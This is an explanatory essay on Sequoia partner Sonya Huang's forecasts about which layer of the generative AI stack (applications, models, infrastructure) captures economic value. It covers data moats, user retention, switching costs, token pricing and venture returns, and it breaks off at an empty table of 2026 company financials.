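# Sonya Huang on where economic value accrues in the AI stack

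## What did Huang predict in 2022 about who would profit from generative AI?

Sonya Huang is a partner at Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests money from institutions such as endowments in young companies. She works mainly on growth investments, which are larger and go to companies past their first stages, and most of her recent deals are in artificial intelligence. Since 2022 she has also written and spoken, usually with her colleague Pat Grady, about which companies will make money from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Their first answer, in September 2022, pointed to the makers of applications, though they never said so that directly.

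### The layers of the stack

People in the industry describe generative AI as a stack of layers, each of which buys from the one below. A lawyer who needs to find every change-of-control clause in two hundred contracts might use an AI legal assistant. Harvey, a start-up that Huang and Grady singled out in their 2023 sequel, *Generative AI's Act Two*, builds such assistants for elite law firms. The assistant belongs to the top layer, applications, which are finished products sold to customers. It gathers the contracts, adds instructions and sends everything to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude that many products run on. Developer tools sit between applications and models. LangChain, for example, is a programming framework that helps application builders link a series of requests to a model.

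The layer beneath the model is infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centres and chips. If the assistant runs on Claude, the model's developer is Anthropic, one of the frontier companies known as labs. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services as its primary cloud provider when it announced its Series H funding round. It had also signed up for capacity on Google's TPU chips and on graphics processors in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined the round as partners. Part of the law firm's subscription reaches these suppliers, though the lawyer sees none of this. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing to go public.

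A lab pays both to train a model and to run it. Training, which sets the model's internal parameters using huge amounts of data, is mostly an upfront cost. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference, and it costs money every time a user submits a request. An application company that rents a lab's model pays for inference through the lab's fees, so its bill rises as customers use its product more.

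Commoditization happens when rival products become interchangeable, so they compete mainly on price. A layer full of commodities tends to earn little, however useful its products are. A moat is a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or profits.

### Three meanings of "value accrues"

When investors ask where value "accrues", they may mean which layer creates the value, which layer keeps it as profit, or which layer gives a venture fund a good return. Huang and Grady often switch between these questions, so some invented numbers for the legal assistant will help separate them.

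Suppose an AI application saves a law firm $1,000 a month per lawyer, and the firm pays $200 for it. The application company pays $120 of that to a lab for inference, spends $70 on staff and sales, and keeps $10. The lab pays $100 of its $120 to a cloud provider and keeps $20, from which it still has to fund training.

All the layers created the $1,000 together, since the lawyer would save nothing without the assistant, the model or the chips. But the law firm kept $800 of it, and the application company, whose name is on the product, kept one percent. The split depends on how hard each party is to replace. If five labs offer equally good models and lawyers trust only one assistant, the assistant's maker can negotiate the $120 down. The lab can raise it if there is only one good model and five similar assistants.

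The fund's return depends on the price it paid for its shares. If it bought a tenth of the application company for $2 million and sold that stake for $60 million when a larger firm acquired the business, it made thirty times its money, whether or not the company ever earned much. A fund that buys into a very profitable cloud provider at a price that already reflects those profits may do no better than the stock market.

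*Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading in November 2026, even though its filing had disclosed huge losses. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reported that at least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their investment. Sequoia invested later, at valuations of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion three months after that, according to Shopifreaks' *Sequoia Capital chases AI deals at valuations it once rejected* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Information. At $1.6 trillion, those purchases were worth at most about 4.2 and 1.7 times what Sequoia had paid, before accounting for the shares Anthropic had issued in between. Despite its losses, Anthropic was therefore an excellent investment for some funds, but only a good one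 for Sequoia's larger purchase.

### The September 2022 essay

Huang and Grady published *Generative AI: A Creative New World* on Sequoia's website about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They divided the field's history into four waves. In the first, before 2015, small models did well at analytical jobs such as fraud detection but could not write convincingly. The second was a race to scale. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a model design that made training on many chips at once much easier, and the computing power used for training grew about a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. The resulting models were impressive but still expensive, hard to run and mostly closed to outsiders. In the third wave, from 2022, costs fell and developers gained access. The fourth was the arrival of "killer apps". Huang and Grady dated this wave "Now" but also wrote that they expected such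 apps to emerge, so it was a forecast, and the rest of the essay depends on it.

Their reasoning for the forecast was short. Models were getting better and cheaper, with "model access trending to free and open source", and so the application layer was ready to take off. They compared the moment to the early smartphone, when GPS, cameras and constant connectivity made room for a handful of hugely successful apps. (The comparison is a little awkward for the thesis, since Apple owned the platform and took a commission of up to 30 percent on app sales.)

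Huang and Grady pictured the application as a user interface plus a "little brain" on top of the "big brain" of a general-purpose model. The little brain comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They expected this to make the model better at the application's own problem, and smaller, so cheaper to run. Legal contract writing was one of their examples. They thought most writing assistants of the time were too general, and that better ones would differ in their fine-tuning and in how well they fitted a profession's way of working.

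The 2022 essay does not rank the layers by expected profit. A ranking has to be inferred from its predictions that the "big brain", the underlying model, would become cheap and widely available, while the best applications would become "durable" and might grow "massive". In the 2023 sequel, Huang and Grady explained that they had expected model companies to specialise in scale and research and application companies in product and interface, and they admitted that this division had not cleanly happened yet.

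But cheaper models raise an application company's margin only while something keeps competitors from undercutting it, because every start-up that wants to sell a legal assistant, for example, can use the same cheap models. Huang and Grady partly acknowledged this problem when they called the first generative apps "somewhat gimmicky and thin", with unclear differentiation and business models.

### From 10 percent to trillions

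The essay argued that generative AI can generate trillions of dollars of economic value, because billions of people do knowledge or creative work and the technology can make them at least 10 percent more efficient or creative.

Getting from 10 percent to trillions of dollars requires a figure for what those people's work is worth, which Huang and Grady left out. Two billion workers whose output averages $10,000 a year produce $20 trillion, and 10 percent of that is $2 trillion. With an average of $20,000, it is $4 trillion. So "trillions" holds up on fairly modest assumptions, provided that the 10 percent is right and that people turn the time they save into more or better work. They gave no measurement for the 10 percent. Their nearest evidence was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in projects that used it, which doesn't show how much more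 efficient the programmers became.

The authors then hoped that generative AI would bring the marginal cost of knowledge work (the cost of one more unit) down towards zero, and that this would produce vast economic value "and commensurate market cap". Market cap is the total worth of a company's shares, which rests on the profits that investors expect. This step is weaker than the last because the authors gave no argument that creating economic value would bring companies matching profits.

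In a competitive market, prices fall with marginal cost. If ten companies can each draft a contract for fifty cents, none of them can charge $500 for long, and the saving goes to the law firm or, if law firms also compete hard, to the firm's clients. If application companies charge users 5 percent of the $2 trillion benefit, they collect $100 billion in revenue. With a 20 percent margin they keep $20 billion, which is a good business but only one percent of the benefit. If competition drives the price down to cost, they keep roughly nothing, even though the total benefit is still $2 trillion. The cheaper creation becomes, the more the authors' case for large company valuations depends on a moat.

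### The data flywheel

They thought the moat might be a flywheel that starts with unusually engaged users. Those users' activity produces data, the company uses the data to improve its model, and the better model attracts more users, who produce more data.

Suppose a lawyer asks the legal assistant for an indemnity clause, gets three drafts, picks the second and rewrites one line. The choice and the rewrite both serve as labels, from which the company learns which draft was best and what was wrong with it, at no extra cost. The company uses many thousands of these labels to improve its prompts (the standing instructions it sends with each request) and fine-tune its little brain. The next lawyer gets a better first draft and recommends the product to a colleague. A newcomer can rent the same big brain immediately but has no record of what lawyers preferred.

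The hard part is starting the cycle in which users help improve the model and a better model attracts more users. Huang and Grady called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since a company needs each to get the other. They suggested beginning as a plugin inside software people already use, to reach its users, and trying to replace that software later. They also expected winners to pick one problem area, such as code or design, where the data would be more specific.

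The loop depends on several assumptions. The company must have permission to train on what its customers do, which a law firm protecting its clients' secrets may well refuse. The data must also contain something the general model lacks, which is probably true of a partner's preferred wording for an unusual indemnity but not of ten thousand requests to shorten an email. Rivals must have no other way to get similar data. Finally, users must care enough about the improvement to switch to the product or stay with it.

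Diminishing returns are another difficulty, because a data flywheel can keep improving the leader's product after it has stopped protecting the leader from rivals. If every doubling of data removes a tenth of the remaining errors, and the leader has twice as much data as its nearest rival, then the leader makes 18 errors per hundred drafts when the rival makes 20. Once both have grown enough that the rival makes only 5, the leader makes 4.5, and few customers would probably pay extra for that difference.

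The little brain also has to stay better than the next big brain. A lab's new general-purpose model may draft better clauses than last year's fine-tuned one, in which case the accumulated data provided a lead of a year at most. Huang and Grady largely abandoned the idea of data as a moat in the 2023 sequel, although by 2026 Huang was again telling companies to build feedback loops from live customer data.

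### Who wrote the essays, and what Sequoia owns

Huang wrote the 2022 essay with Grady, so not every line can be read as her own opinion. They also credited GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, with whole sentences and paragraphs. The 2023 sequel and *2026: This is AGI* are joint work too. The two "Own Your Intelligence" pieces of 2026 are hers alone. Sequoia Capital's website lists her as the sole author of the how-to guide, and she delivered the opening remarks, *Own Your Intelligence*, to about 80 founders and AI leaders, though she credited Grady with a slide about the race between labs and application companies.

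Both authors work for Sequoia Capital, which makes money when the companies it invests in rise in value. Their 2022 essay partly disclosed this interest. It ended with a call for start-ups, their email addresses and a note that Sequoia had already made a number of investments in the field, so it was partly an advertisement to founders. Sequoia's profile, *Sonya Huang*, lists the companies she works with, which cover every layer of the AI stack.

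| Layer | Companies on Huang's list (year Sequoia first invested) |
|---|---|
| Applications | Gong (2019), Apollo (2021), Glean (2022) |
| Developer tools and model hosting | Fireworks AI (2022), Hugging Face (2022), LangChain (2024), fal (2025) |
| Labs | OpenAI (2021), Anthropic (2026) |
| Chips and inference hardware | Etched (2026) |

Sequoia owns stakes in more companies than she lists, so Harvey's absence from her list doesn't show whether Sequoia has invested in it. Mascarenhas reported in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals* that Sequoia had also joined a $6 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab. Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, but Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) named Sequoia among those abandoning that practice.

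In 2022 Sequoia had an incentive to favour applications, because a venture firm needs a steady supply of new companies to fund and there were far more application start-ups than labs. Its investment decisions, like the essay, showed caution about labs. According to Shopifreaks, its former leader Roelof Botha doubted model builders' valuations, and the firm turned down Anthropic when the shares were much cheaper and passed up chances to add to its OpenAI stake. Grady and Alfred Lin took over in November 2025, and by May 2026 Sequoia had invested more than $2 billion in Anthropic's round as a co-leader.

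The firm is therefore on both sides of the contest Huang writes about. In Anthropic's funding announcement, Lin praised Claude for learning "the context, the processes, the judgment" of the businesses that use it. Application companies hope to keep much the same knowledge for themselves. Huang's advice that these companies own their models also benefits a portfolio company, Fireworks, which her profile describes as the leading "own your intelligence" platform. Its founder led a workshop at the event where she spoke.

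Sequoia's holdings are broad enough that it can gain whichever layer wins, so it is hard to accuse Huang of simply promoting one layer. But the firm still has a stake in the belief that some layer will win. The 2022 essay did not discuss the outcome that suits Sequoia least, in which competition leaves most of the trillions with the people who use the products.

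## What does Huang think keeps customers from leaving?

Since 2023, Huang has argued that customers stay with an AI product mainly because they have built their work around it. She and Grady had previously expected the data that users generate to keep customers from leaving. *Generative AI's Act Two*, which they published on Sequoia Capital's website in September 2023, lists this belief in data moats as the last of five things they had got wrong a year earlier.

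The first error on the list, underestimating how fast models would improve, helps explain the fifth. They had expected to wait nearly a decade for code as good as an intern's or speech that didn't sound mechanical, but a year later they thought both had already arrived. When models improve that fast, the gains an application company makes by training its own model quickly lose value. The next generations of foundation models, they wrote, "may very well obliterate any data moats that startups generate". They made a partial exception for fields with very specialised, hard-to-get data. Otherwise, they thought "workflows and user networks" looked more durable.

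They didn't explain why, but the legal assistant shows how it might work. A law firm that has used one for a year has built a workflow by loading its templates, settling which partner approves which draft and teaching its associates to use the assistant. A better foundation model doesn't come with that workflow, and the assistant's maker can usually rent the better model too, so a release that wipes out a data lead may leave the workflow intact. A user network is an advantage that grows with the number of users. If the firm's clients mark up contracts in the same assistant, the firm can't easily leave without persuading them to leave too.

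But the same essay cited "terrible user retention" as a problem. If the moat is in the customers, and customers kept leaving, most of these companies did not yet have one.

### Four days a month

The authors measured engagement by DAU/MAU, a product's average number of daily users divided by its number of monthly users. The median for generative AI apps was 14 percent. Some of the best consumer companies had 60 to 65 percent, and WhatsApp had 85 percent.

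If 14 percent of an app's monthly users open it on an average day, they each use it about four days in a 30-day month, on average. At 65 percent, they would use it nearly 20 days. Huang and Grady concluded that people did not yet find enough value in AI products to use them daily. That may be right, but they were comparing the median AI app with some of the best consumer products in the world. The median recipe app would also be used far less often than WhatsApp.

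Different patterns of use can also produce the same average. An app gets 14 percent if 11 people use it every day and 89 try it once, or if a hundred people each use it about once a week. In the first case, the app has a small group of devoted users who might pay a lot.

For work products, frequency can be a poor guide to value. A lawyer who uses the assistant one day a month, for a big acquisition, has a ratio of daily to monthly use (DAU/MAU) of about 3 percent, but the firm may be delighted with it. Someone who opens a tool every working day reaches only about 70 percent, and software that clears support tickets in the background may have hardly any daily users. The ratio also doesn't reflect departures, because people who quit drop out of both counts. An app could replace all its users every month and keep a steady DAU/MAU, so investors also look at retention, the share of new users who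 are still using the product after a month or a year.

### Did engagement improve?

In *The AI opportunity* (2024), the opening remarks at Sequoia's AI Ascent conference that March, Huang reported that AI apps still fell far short of other mobile apps on both measures. Most people tinkered with AI once a week or once a month. Users told her team that they left because AI didn't meet their expectations. They saw a magical demo on Twitter, then found that the model wasn't smart enough to do the same thing reliably.

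Her remedy was smarter base models, which she expected to arrive soon. They would keep people using AI apps, but wouldn't help one application company hold its customers against another that pays to use the same model. Her comparison with the iPhone doesn't explain how a company keeps its customers either. She recalled that early App Store hits included a flashlight and a beer-drinking app, while Instagram and DoorDash came years later. The flashlight then became a built-in feature of the phone, so people kept using flashlights but no longer needed the companies that had sold them the apps.

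Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) credits her with reporting that, by May 2025, retention had improved and coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", meaning that programmers badly wanted what these companies sold. A week later she told the hosts of TBPN (2025), a daily technology talk show, that ChatGPT's DAU/MAU was in line with Reddit's and approaching Google's. She seems to have remembered the old 14 percent as ChatGPT's figure, but the 2023 essay gave it as the median for generative AI apps. If so, part of the improvement comes from comparing a typical app with the most popular one.

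*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), from the rival venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives more recent estimates from the data companies Yipit and SensorTower. The ratios for Grok and Meta AI below are calculated from the report's counts of daily and monthly users.

| Product | DAU/MAU | Days of use in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Median generative AI app, 2023 | 14% | 4 |
| Meta AI, December 2025 | 16% | 5 |
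| Gemini, 2025 | 21% | 6 |
| Grok, December 2025 | 25% | 7–8 |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 36% | 11 |
| Some of the best consumer companies, 2023 | 60–65% | 18–20 |
| WhatsApp, 2023 | 85% | 25–26 |

ChatGPT's users have formed a habit, though one well short of the standard Huang and Grady set. Half of its desktop users were still using it after twelve months, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. For most of 2025, fewer than 10 percent of its weekly users visited another big model provider. Huang had noticed the same loyalty among experts. When Sequoia asked its conference audience to pick one model for the rest of their lives, more than half chose OpenAI's, which was not at the top of the leaderboards. She also pointed to the memory and the links to other applications that OpenAI was adding. A user who leaves after a year of using these features has to explain everything again to a new assistant.

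Gemini's desktop users still grew 155 percent in a year, against 23 percent for ChatGPT, and Moore and Moore attribute much of Gemini's growth to new image models. The retention gap was much smaller among paying users, with ChatGPT keeping 68 percent after twelve months and Gemini 57 percent.

The bigger problem for Huang's argument about application companies is that all four AI products named in the table belong to companies that train their own models, so the best evidence that AI users stay is about the labs. Huang more or less accepted this on TBPN. She expected companies like OpenAI and xAI to win much of the market for general-purpose applications, and said that many of the companies Sequoia was backing served specific industries or jobs. She gave no retention figures for those companies, which include Harvey and the customer-service firm Sierra.

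### Character.AI

The standout company in the 2023 essay was Character.AI, where people talk to AI companions. Huang and Grady exempted it from their complaint about engagement and praised its two-hour average, which they called time in the app in one place and session length in another. In 2024 Huang still said that usage in "AI friendship" implied very strong user love. As late as December 2025, Moore and Moore listed Character.AI among breakout consumer products.

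Character.AI's founders returned to Google in August 2024 under a deal that also gave Google a licence to the company's technology. In late 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat, which shut out customers who had not chosen to leave.

The lawsuits against Character.AI make it an imperfect test of whether engagement protects a business, since legal trouble can hurt a company even when its users love it. But the lawsuits may be partly connected to the engagement, because a companion that a teenager talks to for hours carries risks that a contract-drafting tool doesn't. Heavy use is also good for the company only if it brings in more money than it costs. Somebody has to pay for the inference throughout a two-hour conversation, whereas a WhatsApp message costs almost nothing to deliver.

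### Vibe revenue

In 2025 Sequoia's partners began to warn founders about "vibe revenue". The Fighter's World article *Key Takeaways from Sequoia AI Ascent 2025* attributes the warning on stage to Grady. Huang used the phrase a week later on TBPN as "what I call vibe revenue", but she probably didn't coin it, since her colleague Jess Lee credited it to the entrepreneur Greg Isenberg. Lee meant income from curiosity, novelty or the fear of missing out, which grows fast at first and then disappears. Huang complained more about start-ups that counted business customers' pilots (trial projects) as revenue and had terrible retention.

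An example shows why investors fall for it. Two companies each sign up 10,000 new subscribers a month. One loses half its subscribers every month, and the other loses 5 percent. In the second month they have 15,000 and 19,500 subscribers, so both seem to be growing fast. By the twelfth month the first company has leveled off at about 20,000, and the second has about 92,000.

Grady applied the same standard to data. According to Fighter's World's summary, he said a data flywheel is meaningless unless it improves adoption, engagement or retention. So less than two years after "Act Two", Sequoia's advice again included the flywheel, provided it helps keep customers.

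### Switching costs

High retention doesn't prove that a company has a moat, because customers may be staying only while its product is the best available. A moat matters when a rival's product is equally good and cheaper. Customers then stay because of switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in moving.

One of the TBPN hosts asked Huang why the prices of AI products that replace human labour wouldn't fall to the level of ordinary software, since the companies selling them compete with each other as well as with people. Huang said Sequoia debated this all the time. She agreed that competition will erode the margin where switching costs are low and the product adds little to the underlying model, but she thought many products were harder for customers to leave.

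Her first example was medical transcription. When Sequoia called hospital technology chiefs for references, they told her they would choose one vendor and keep it for the rest of their lives. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because buyers who intend to stay might still switch if a competitor offers half the price at renewal.

Gong, a company she works with, is a better example because it has been around longer. It records and analyses sales calls, and the theory was always that transcription would become a commodity. Huang said this "very much hasn't happened", because sales teams standardise their processes on Gong, train all their staff on it and keep their data there. Gong's customers would be reluctant to abandon years of their own call records even if those records had never improved a model, whereas the 2022 flywheel depended on data improving models.

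But perhaps transcription did become a commodity, and Gong survived by selling something else. In Sequoia's *Gong's Amit Bendov*, a podcast interview with the company's founder, Huang introduced Gong as a transcription tool that had grown into a broader "revenue intelligence platform". This reading would still support her view of workflows, but it would mean that a company can't rely on the product that first won its customers.

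Switching costs can be worth a lot even when they look modest. Say a firm of 100 lawyers pays $200 a month per lawyer for its assistant, and a rival offers an equally good one for $150. Switching would save the firm $60,000 a year. But if each lawyer loses ten hours to retraining, at $300 an hour, switching would cost $300,000, which would take five years to recover, so the firm stays. In the earlier example, the assistant's maker kept $10 of its $200, and matching the rival's price would have turned that into a loss of $40.

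The protection covers only customers who have already signed. Rivals can still undercut each other to win new ones, and they may give away in discounts much of what they hope to earn later. Huang described this part of the market as a "run like hell" business. Sequoia had just backed a start-up that uses AI to troubleshoot software systems, and four other companies were trying to do the same. In April 2026, Grady was still telling founders to build moats "from the customer back", according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

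### Start-ups against incumbents

Switching costs favour whoever already has the customer, and in business software that is usually an established firm. Underestimating these firms was the fourth error on Huang and Grady's 2023 list. Google had released Bard and Duet, Adobe had released Firefly, and many parts of the market now had "more competition than opportunity".

A year later, Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1* described a race between start-ups trying to find customers for their products and incumbents trying to build products for the customers they already had. Foundation models seemed to help the incumbents, who could use the same models as start-ups and already had the data and distribution. The partners' default view was therefore that incumbents would do fine, and that start-ups should mostly go after work that people still did by hand.

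Then they added that they were "no longer so sure". Turning a model into something a business can rely on takes a great deal of engineering, and incumbents might not be good at it. They recalled how the companies that sold software for customers' own servers had scoffed at online subscriptions. The switch changed how companies built, sold and priced their products, though running a server for someone else had sounded easy, and very few of the old firms managed it.

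Huang and Grady's new evidence was Day.ai, which makes software for tracking customers and sales. Salesforce is the established product, and consultants earn billions of dollars configuring it for each company. Day.ai generates a tailored system from a company's email and calendar and a one-page questionnaire. Huang and Grady wrote that people were already switching, though they gave no numbers and admitted that the product still lacked some features.

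SaaStr's *If Growth Isn't Accelerating, You're Not an AI Company* proposes a blunter test for incumbents, which is whether growth has picked up since they added AI. A software firm could fail that test without losing any customers, if they keep the old product but spend new money elsewhere. That outcome would fit the partners' default view better than their doubts.

Day.ai is also a problem for the idea that workflows protect start-ups. The time and money customers spend configuring Salesforce are a switching cost, and Day.ai's selling point is that AI can do much of the configuring. If a similar tool cut the law firm's retraining from ten hours per lawyer to one, moving to the cheaper assistant would cost $30,000 and pay for itself in six months.

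## Why did Huang expect cheaper models and longer reasoning to favour applications?

Switching costs help an application company keep its customers, but they don't explain why a law firm would buy an application when it could send its contracts straight to Claude or GPT. Huang and Grady gave their fullest answer in "Act o1", an essay Sequoia published in October 2024. The title refers to o1, an OpenAI model that spends time reasoning before it answers. They expected models to keep getting cheaper and better at reasoning, and they called applications "one of the only sound methods to build enduring value".

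### The argument

They started from the claim that only a few companies could still afford to compete in foundation models. They named two alliances, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, plus Google and Meta. These rivals kept overtaking one another and cutting prices. The price per token for GPT-4 had fallen 98 percent since OpenAI's previous developer conference. (A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and labs usually charge by the million.)

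A general model lacks information about how a particular firm does its work, even if the model gets cheaper. Huang and Grady thought lab researchers didn't want to learn the details of every profession, and that it made economic sense for labs to "stop at the API", the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. An application company could then buy access to a model at falling prices, add the customer's procedures and charge for the finished job.

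The claims about few sellers and fierce price competition are in tension. A market with four or five sellers often has high prices, because each seller knows the others will match any cut. Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board, nevertheless predicted in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models* that models would end up like cloud computing, with a handful of players and relatively low margins. But cloud computing is an odd example of a low-margin business. In Excess Returns' *Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*, the analyst Azeem Azhar recalled that until about five years ago the big cloud providers had gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) of 50 to 60 percent.

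The 98 percent price cut is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out what the tokens cost to produce. If a lab cuts its price from $30 to 60 cents per million tokens while better chips and software cut its cost from $20 to 20 cents, its margin rises from a third to two thirds.

### Cognitive architectures

Huang and Grady called the missing procedures a "cognitive architecture", the flow of code and model requests that turns a user's input into an action or an answer. It typically includes several models with a router that chooses between them, databases that supply relevant documents, compliance checks, and logic that follows how a person would do the job.

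Their main example was Factory, a start-up whose coding agents, called droids, each have an architecture for one kind of task. To move a service from one back-end system to another, a droid works out the dependencies, proposes code changes, adds tests and asks a human to review the plan. After approval, it makes the changes across all the files in a development environment and merges them only if every test passes. A general model could write any of this code, but Factory contributes the order of the steps, the timing of the human review and the rule about tests.

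Manny Medina, whose company Paid sells billing software to AI businesses, doubted that fixed sequences like this were the best design. He told Grady in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Pricing in the AI Era* that a hallucination early in the chain spoils everything after it. If each of ten steps is right 95 percent of the time, and nothing catches the errors, all ten are right only about 60 percent of the time. Medina would rather leave most of the task to the model and put the effort into checking the results.

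If he is right, a better model makes much of the architecture unnecessary. Huang and Grady came close to conceding this at the end of their essay. They described most architectures to date as using clever workarounds for models' limits, and said that these abilities were now "becoming baked deeper into the models themselves". They welcomed this because it would make applications more capable, but it would also make rival applications more capable. The tests and human approvals will probably stay useful longer than the sequence of steps, because a company will want to check changes to its software however good the model is.

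### Price per token and cost per task

The reasoning in o1 relies on inference-time compute, which is extra computation done while answering. Huang and Grady explained it with the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate experts from about 30 million moves. During a game, it simulated many possible continuations, scored them and chose the move with the highest expected value. It couldn't beat the best humans without that search, and it played better when it had more time.

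For language models, the hard part is scoring an answer. A Go program can play a simulated game to the end and check who won, and a coding agent can run the tests. A travel itinerary or a summary of a contract's key terms has no check that simple. Huang and Grady gave this as the reason o1 was stronger at coding and mathematics than at writing. By the same logic, longer reasoning should have helped Factory sooner than it helped the legal assistant.

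Longer reasoning also costs money. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the legal assistant needs 10,000 tokens to review a contract, the review costs 30 cents at $30 per million tokens. A 98 percent price cut lowers that to 0.6 cents. But if the assistant reasons at length and uses 500,000 tokens, fifty times as many, the review costs 30 cents again.

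Grady described this to Medina as a "horse race between volume and price". Recent prices suggest that volume may well grow faster than prices fall. Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, told The Stanford Review in 2026 that the price of GPT inference had fallen from roughly $30 per million tokens to about $5 in three years. At the lower price, a task that uses six times as many tokens as before costs about the same.

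The price of the best models hasn't fallen nearly as far as GPT-4's did. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is in the same range as Agrawal's old $30. Last year's level of ability gets cheap quickly, but an application company that has promised its customers the best available model still pays roughly the old price per token and uses many more tokens.

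### The shortage of computing power

In "Act Two", on Sequoia Capital's website, Huang and Grady admitted that in 2022 they hadn't anticipated how far demand would outstrip the supply of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. For many companies, access to Nvidia's newest chips limited growth more than customer demand did. Some companies sold subscriptions that let customers skip the queue and use better models.

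The shortage has since spread well beyond GPUs. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, which Huang didn't write, reported that the chip manufacturer TSMC had raised its revenue by 50 percent since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10 percent. Generators, cooling units and skilled construction workers were other likely bottlenecks, and an AI data centre takes about two years to build. Azhar modelled demand over the next five to ten years and found that memory chips were the tightest constraint. The three companies that dominate that market had sold out a year ahead. Azhar's interviewer quoted figures from his report showing that memory rose from 2 percent of the cost of a data centre in 2021 to 18 percent by 2026.

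*AI in 2026* forecast that application companies' margins would improve as new data centres opened and compute got cheaper, but also that many of those data centres would be late. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was still renting $5.0 billion of compute at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quoted the company's explanation that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

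### Selling finished work

Huang and Grady thought application companies could avoid being tied to the price of tokens by charging for results. Software companies had moved to the internet as "software-as-a-service", a $350 billion opportunity by Huang and Grady's count. The pair called the AI version "service-as-a-software". A company that sells a law firm finished contract reviews, rather than a tool for its lawyers, competes for the firm's spending on labour instead of its software budget. They wrote that this services market is worth trillions of dollars across the economy.

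Huang and Grady took Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, as their model. Taylor explained that Sierra's typical customer pays a rate agreed in advance each time the agent resolves an issue by itself. If the agent has to hand the conversation to a person, which Huang and Grady called a "graceful failure mode", Sierra charges nothing but has still paid for the computing.

For example, a hypothetical vendor charges $1.50 per resolved case, spends 50 cents on computing per conversation and resolves 70 of every 100 cases. For each 100 cases, it takes in $105 and spends $50 on computing, which leaves $55 for everything else. If a confusing product recall lowers the resolution rate to 30 percent, revenue falls to $45, less than the $50 spent on computing.

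Longer reasoning can reduce the vendor's profit even when it resolves more cases. Suppose a better model resolves 90 cases instead of 70 but costs $1 per conversation. Revenue rises to $135 and computing costs rise to $100, leaving the vendor $35. Extra reasoning raises profit only if its added cost per conversation is less than the price of a resolution times the rise in the resolution rate. Here that limit is 30 cents ($1.50 × 20 percentage points), but the added cost is 50 cents. The vendor could ask for a higher price per resolution if no competitor is offering a lower one.

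Medina added that many vendors don't know which of their customers are profitable, because they see their computing bill only as a total. Agents that talk on the phone or appear as video avatars also incur charges from other suppliers, which can exceed the cost of the model. He sells software that tracks all this, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but his claim sounds plausible for young companies that accepted whatever pricing the customer wanted.

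He also thought customers were getting most of the benefit. A junior sales representative costs an American company up to $90,000 a year, and Medina suggested charging $20,000, plus bonuses for results, for an agent that does equivalent work. The customer would save up to $70,000 before bonuses. Labour costs limit what a vendor can charge, but Medina said around 50 companies were selling similar sales agents, so competition may push prices far below that limit.

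### Harnesses

By January 2026 Huang and Grady had a new account of how labs and application companies would divide the work. In Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*, they wrote that two methods were helping agents stay on track through long tasks. One is reinforcement learning, in which a lab trains the model by rewarding success. The other is designing a harness, the software around a model that supplies its context, tools and memory, for example by condensing the record of a long job so that the agent can keep track of it. They called scaling reinforcement learning "the domain of the research labs" and assigned harness design to the application layer.

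They named Manus, Factory's droids and Claude Code as products with exceptional harnesses. Anthropic, a lab, makes Claude Code, so their examples don't cleanly separate application companies from labs.

The essay's forecast of heavier AI use also made cost more important. "Remember all that talk of selling work?" they wrote. "Now it's possible." They expected people to go from using AI a few times a day to running several agents in parallel all day, and cited the research group METR's finding that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every seven months. If the tokens per task grow at the same pace, the price per token has to fall about 90 percent every two years to keep the cost of a typical task steady. Longer tasks are usually worth more to the customer too, so higher costs are mainly a danger for companies that have promised unlimited use or a fixed price.

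### A verdict for venture funds

"Act o1" ends with a ranking of the layers of the AI stack. Huang and Grady called infrastructure a "terrible place for venture capitalists to be". They thought the big cloud companies were building for strategic reasons, to keep their rivals from getting ahead, whatever the return on each data centre.

They were nearly as critical of the model layer. They argued that cloud companies were investing in labs that would spend the money on cloud computing, which returned it to the cloud companies as revenue, and that other investors were dazzled by the science. They thought developer tools were more promising, because about 15 companies in that layer had reached $1 billion in revenue during the move to the cloud. Applications interested them most, because about 20 application companies had reached that level in the cloud era and another 20 in mobile.

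These counts measure how many chances a fund has to find a winner, and have little to do with where the industry's profit goes. A layer with one very profitable company and no room for a second is useless to a venture fund that hasn't already invested in that company. Huang and Grady made this point when they wished good luck to anyone who wanted to compete with Nvidia. Sequoia itself later departed from the ranking by investing in both Etched and Anthropic.

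### Revenue and profit in 2026

Nvidia and Anthropic now publish accounts that allow a rough comparison. Nvidia reported its figures in November. Cape Fear Advisors explained in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI's figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public, not from a public filing.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Share of revenue |
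|---|---|---|---|---|
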